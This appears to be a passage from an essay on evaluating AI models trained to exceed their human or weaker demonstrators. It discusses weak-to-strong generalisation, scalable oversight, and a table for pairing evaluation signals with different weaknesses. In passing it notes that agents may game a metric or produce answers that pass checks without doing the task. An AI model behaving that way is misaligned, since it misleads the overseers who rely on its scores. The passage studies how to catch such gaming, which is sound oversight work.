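Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. One worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics. In a trial on Anthropic's production system, one method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. An evaluator likewise needs tasks that nobody has used during development, because a score that people or agents have been trying to raise no longer measures what it did at the start.

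### Will the result carry over?

Every test of this kind uses tasks that people can check, which may differ in important ways from the uncheckable tasks where the evaluator wants to use the signal. Checkable tasks tend to be short and well defined, and the model may know more about them because people have written down the answers.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results might not carry over to future models. Their student models may have been bad at imitating small models' mistakes, whereas future models will probably be good at imitating people's. The students had also been trained on a great deal of human writing at the level the experiment required, so the right answers may have been easy to bring out, and knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to reach.

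Copying mistakes is a particular concern for imitation-trained models. In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. But a model trained on millions of human chess moves has learned a lot about the mistakes people make, so it may copy them easily. An evaluator shouldn't assume that such a model will correct its demonstrators as readily as GPT-4 corrected a small model.

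Bowman and colleagues answer the general objection by aiming for methods that work on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across many tasks and increasingly capable models. A record of such successes would be useful. If a method succeeded on its first attempt at each of 20 new tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 14%. But this calculation assumes that the next task resembles the first 20, and anyone raising the objection would reject that assumption.

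Evaluators can make the assumption more plausible by measuring how a signal changes as the gap between demonstrator and model grows. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students had a higher PGR on language tasks but a lower one in chess. A signal that gets steadily worse as the gap widens is unlikely to improve on harder tasks. A signal that stays reliable through several increases in the gap might work for one more, but there is no good reason to trust it for ten more.

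Leike replies that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, though he acknowledges exceptions, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to verify. He also says that knowing when to trust the assistant is still an open problem, because on harder tasks people can't check the assistant's work either.

These replies make the tests useful, though they don't remove the objection. Failure is strong evidence, since a judge that can't rank chess models correctly, where an engine can check the ranking, shouldn't be trusted on business strategy. A signal that passes can justifiably be used on similar tasks with similar gaps in ability. The further a task is from those conditions, the more the evaluator should rely on real outcomes, even if there are only a few.

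### Choosing two signals

A test can't cover everything, so an evaluator should use two signals that are likely to fail for different reasons. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Two AI judges trained on the same people's preferences are therefore a poor pair. The evaluator should also decide in advance what to do if the signals disagree.

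| What anyone can learn about the truth | First signal | Second signal, with different weaknesses | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can check the answer at once, as with a chess puzzle or a program's tests | Score on the automatic check, using new tasks | Expert review of a random sample of passes and failures, to catch answers that pass without doing the task | Go by the experts on the sampled cases, repair the check and score every model again |
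| The truth arrives later, as with a forecast or a robot's assembly attempt | Outcomes of the cases that have finished, compared with the demonstrator's on the same cases | Consistency checks for forecasts, or blind expert ratings of robot runs, which don't depend on luck in a few outcomes | Keep the demonstrator in charge and collect more outcomes, which then decide |
| The decision hides the outcome, as when a judge jails a defendant | Estimates from past records, with bounds for the missing outcomes | Logical checks that need no outcomes, such as whether a worse criminal record ever helps a defendant | Fix any logical violations, limit the model to decisions the records cover, and run a small supervised trial on the rest |
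| People dispute the truth, as with the better of two summaries | Blind preference comparisons by a named group of judges, with the demonstrator's work included | A separate check of each factual claim against its sources, which style can't easily influence | Reject work with serious factual errors, then report the preferences of each group separately |
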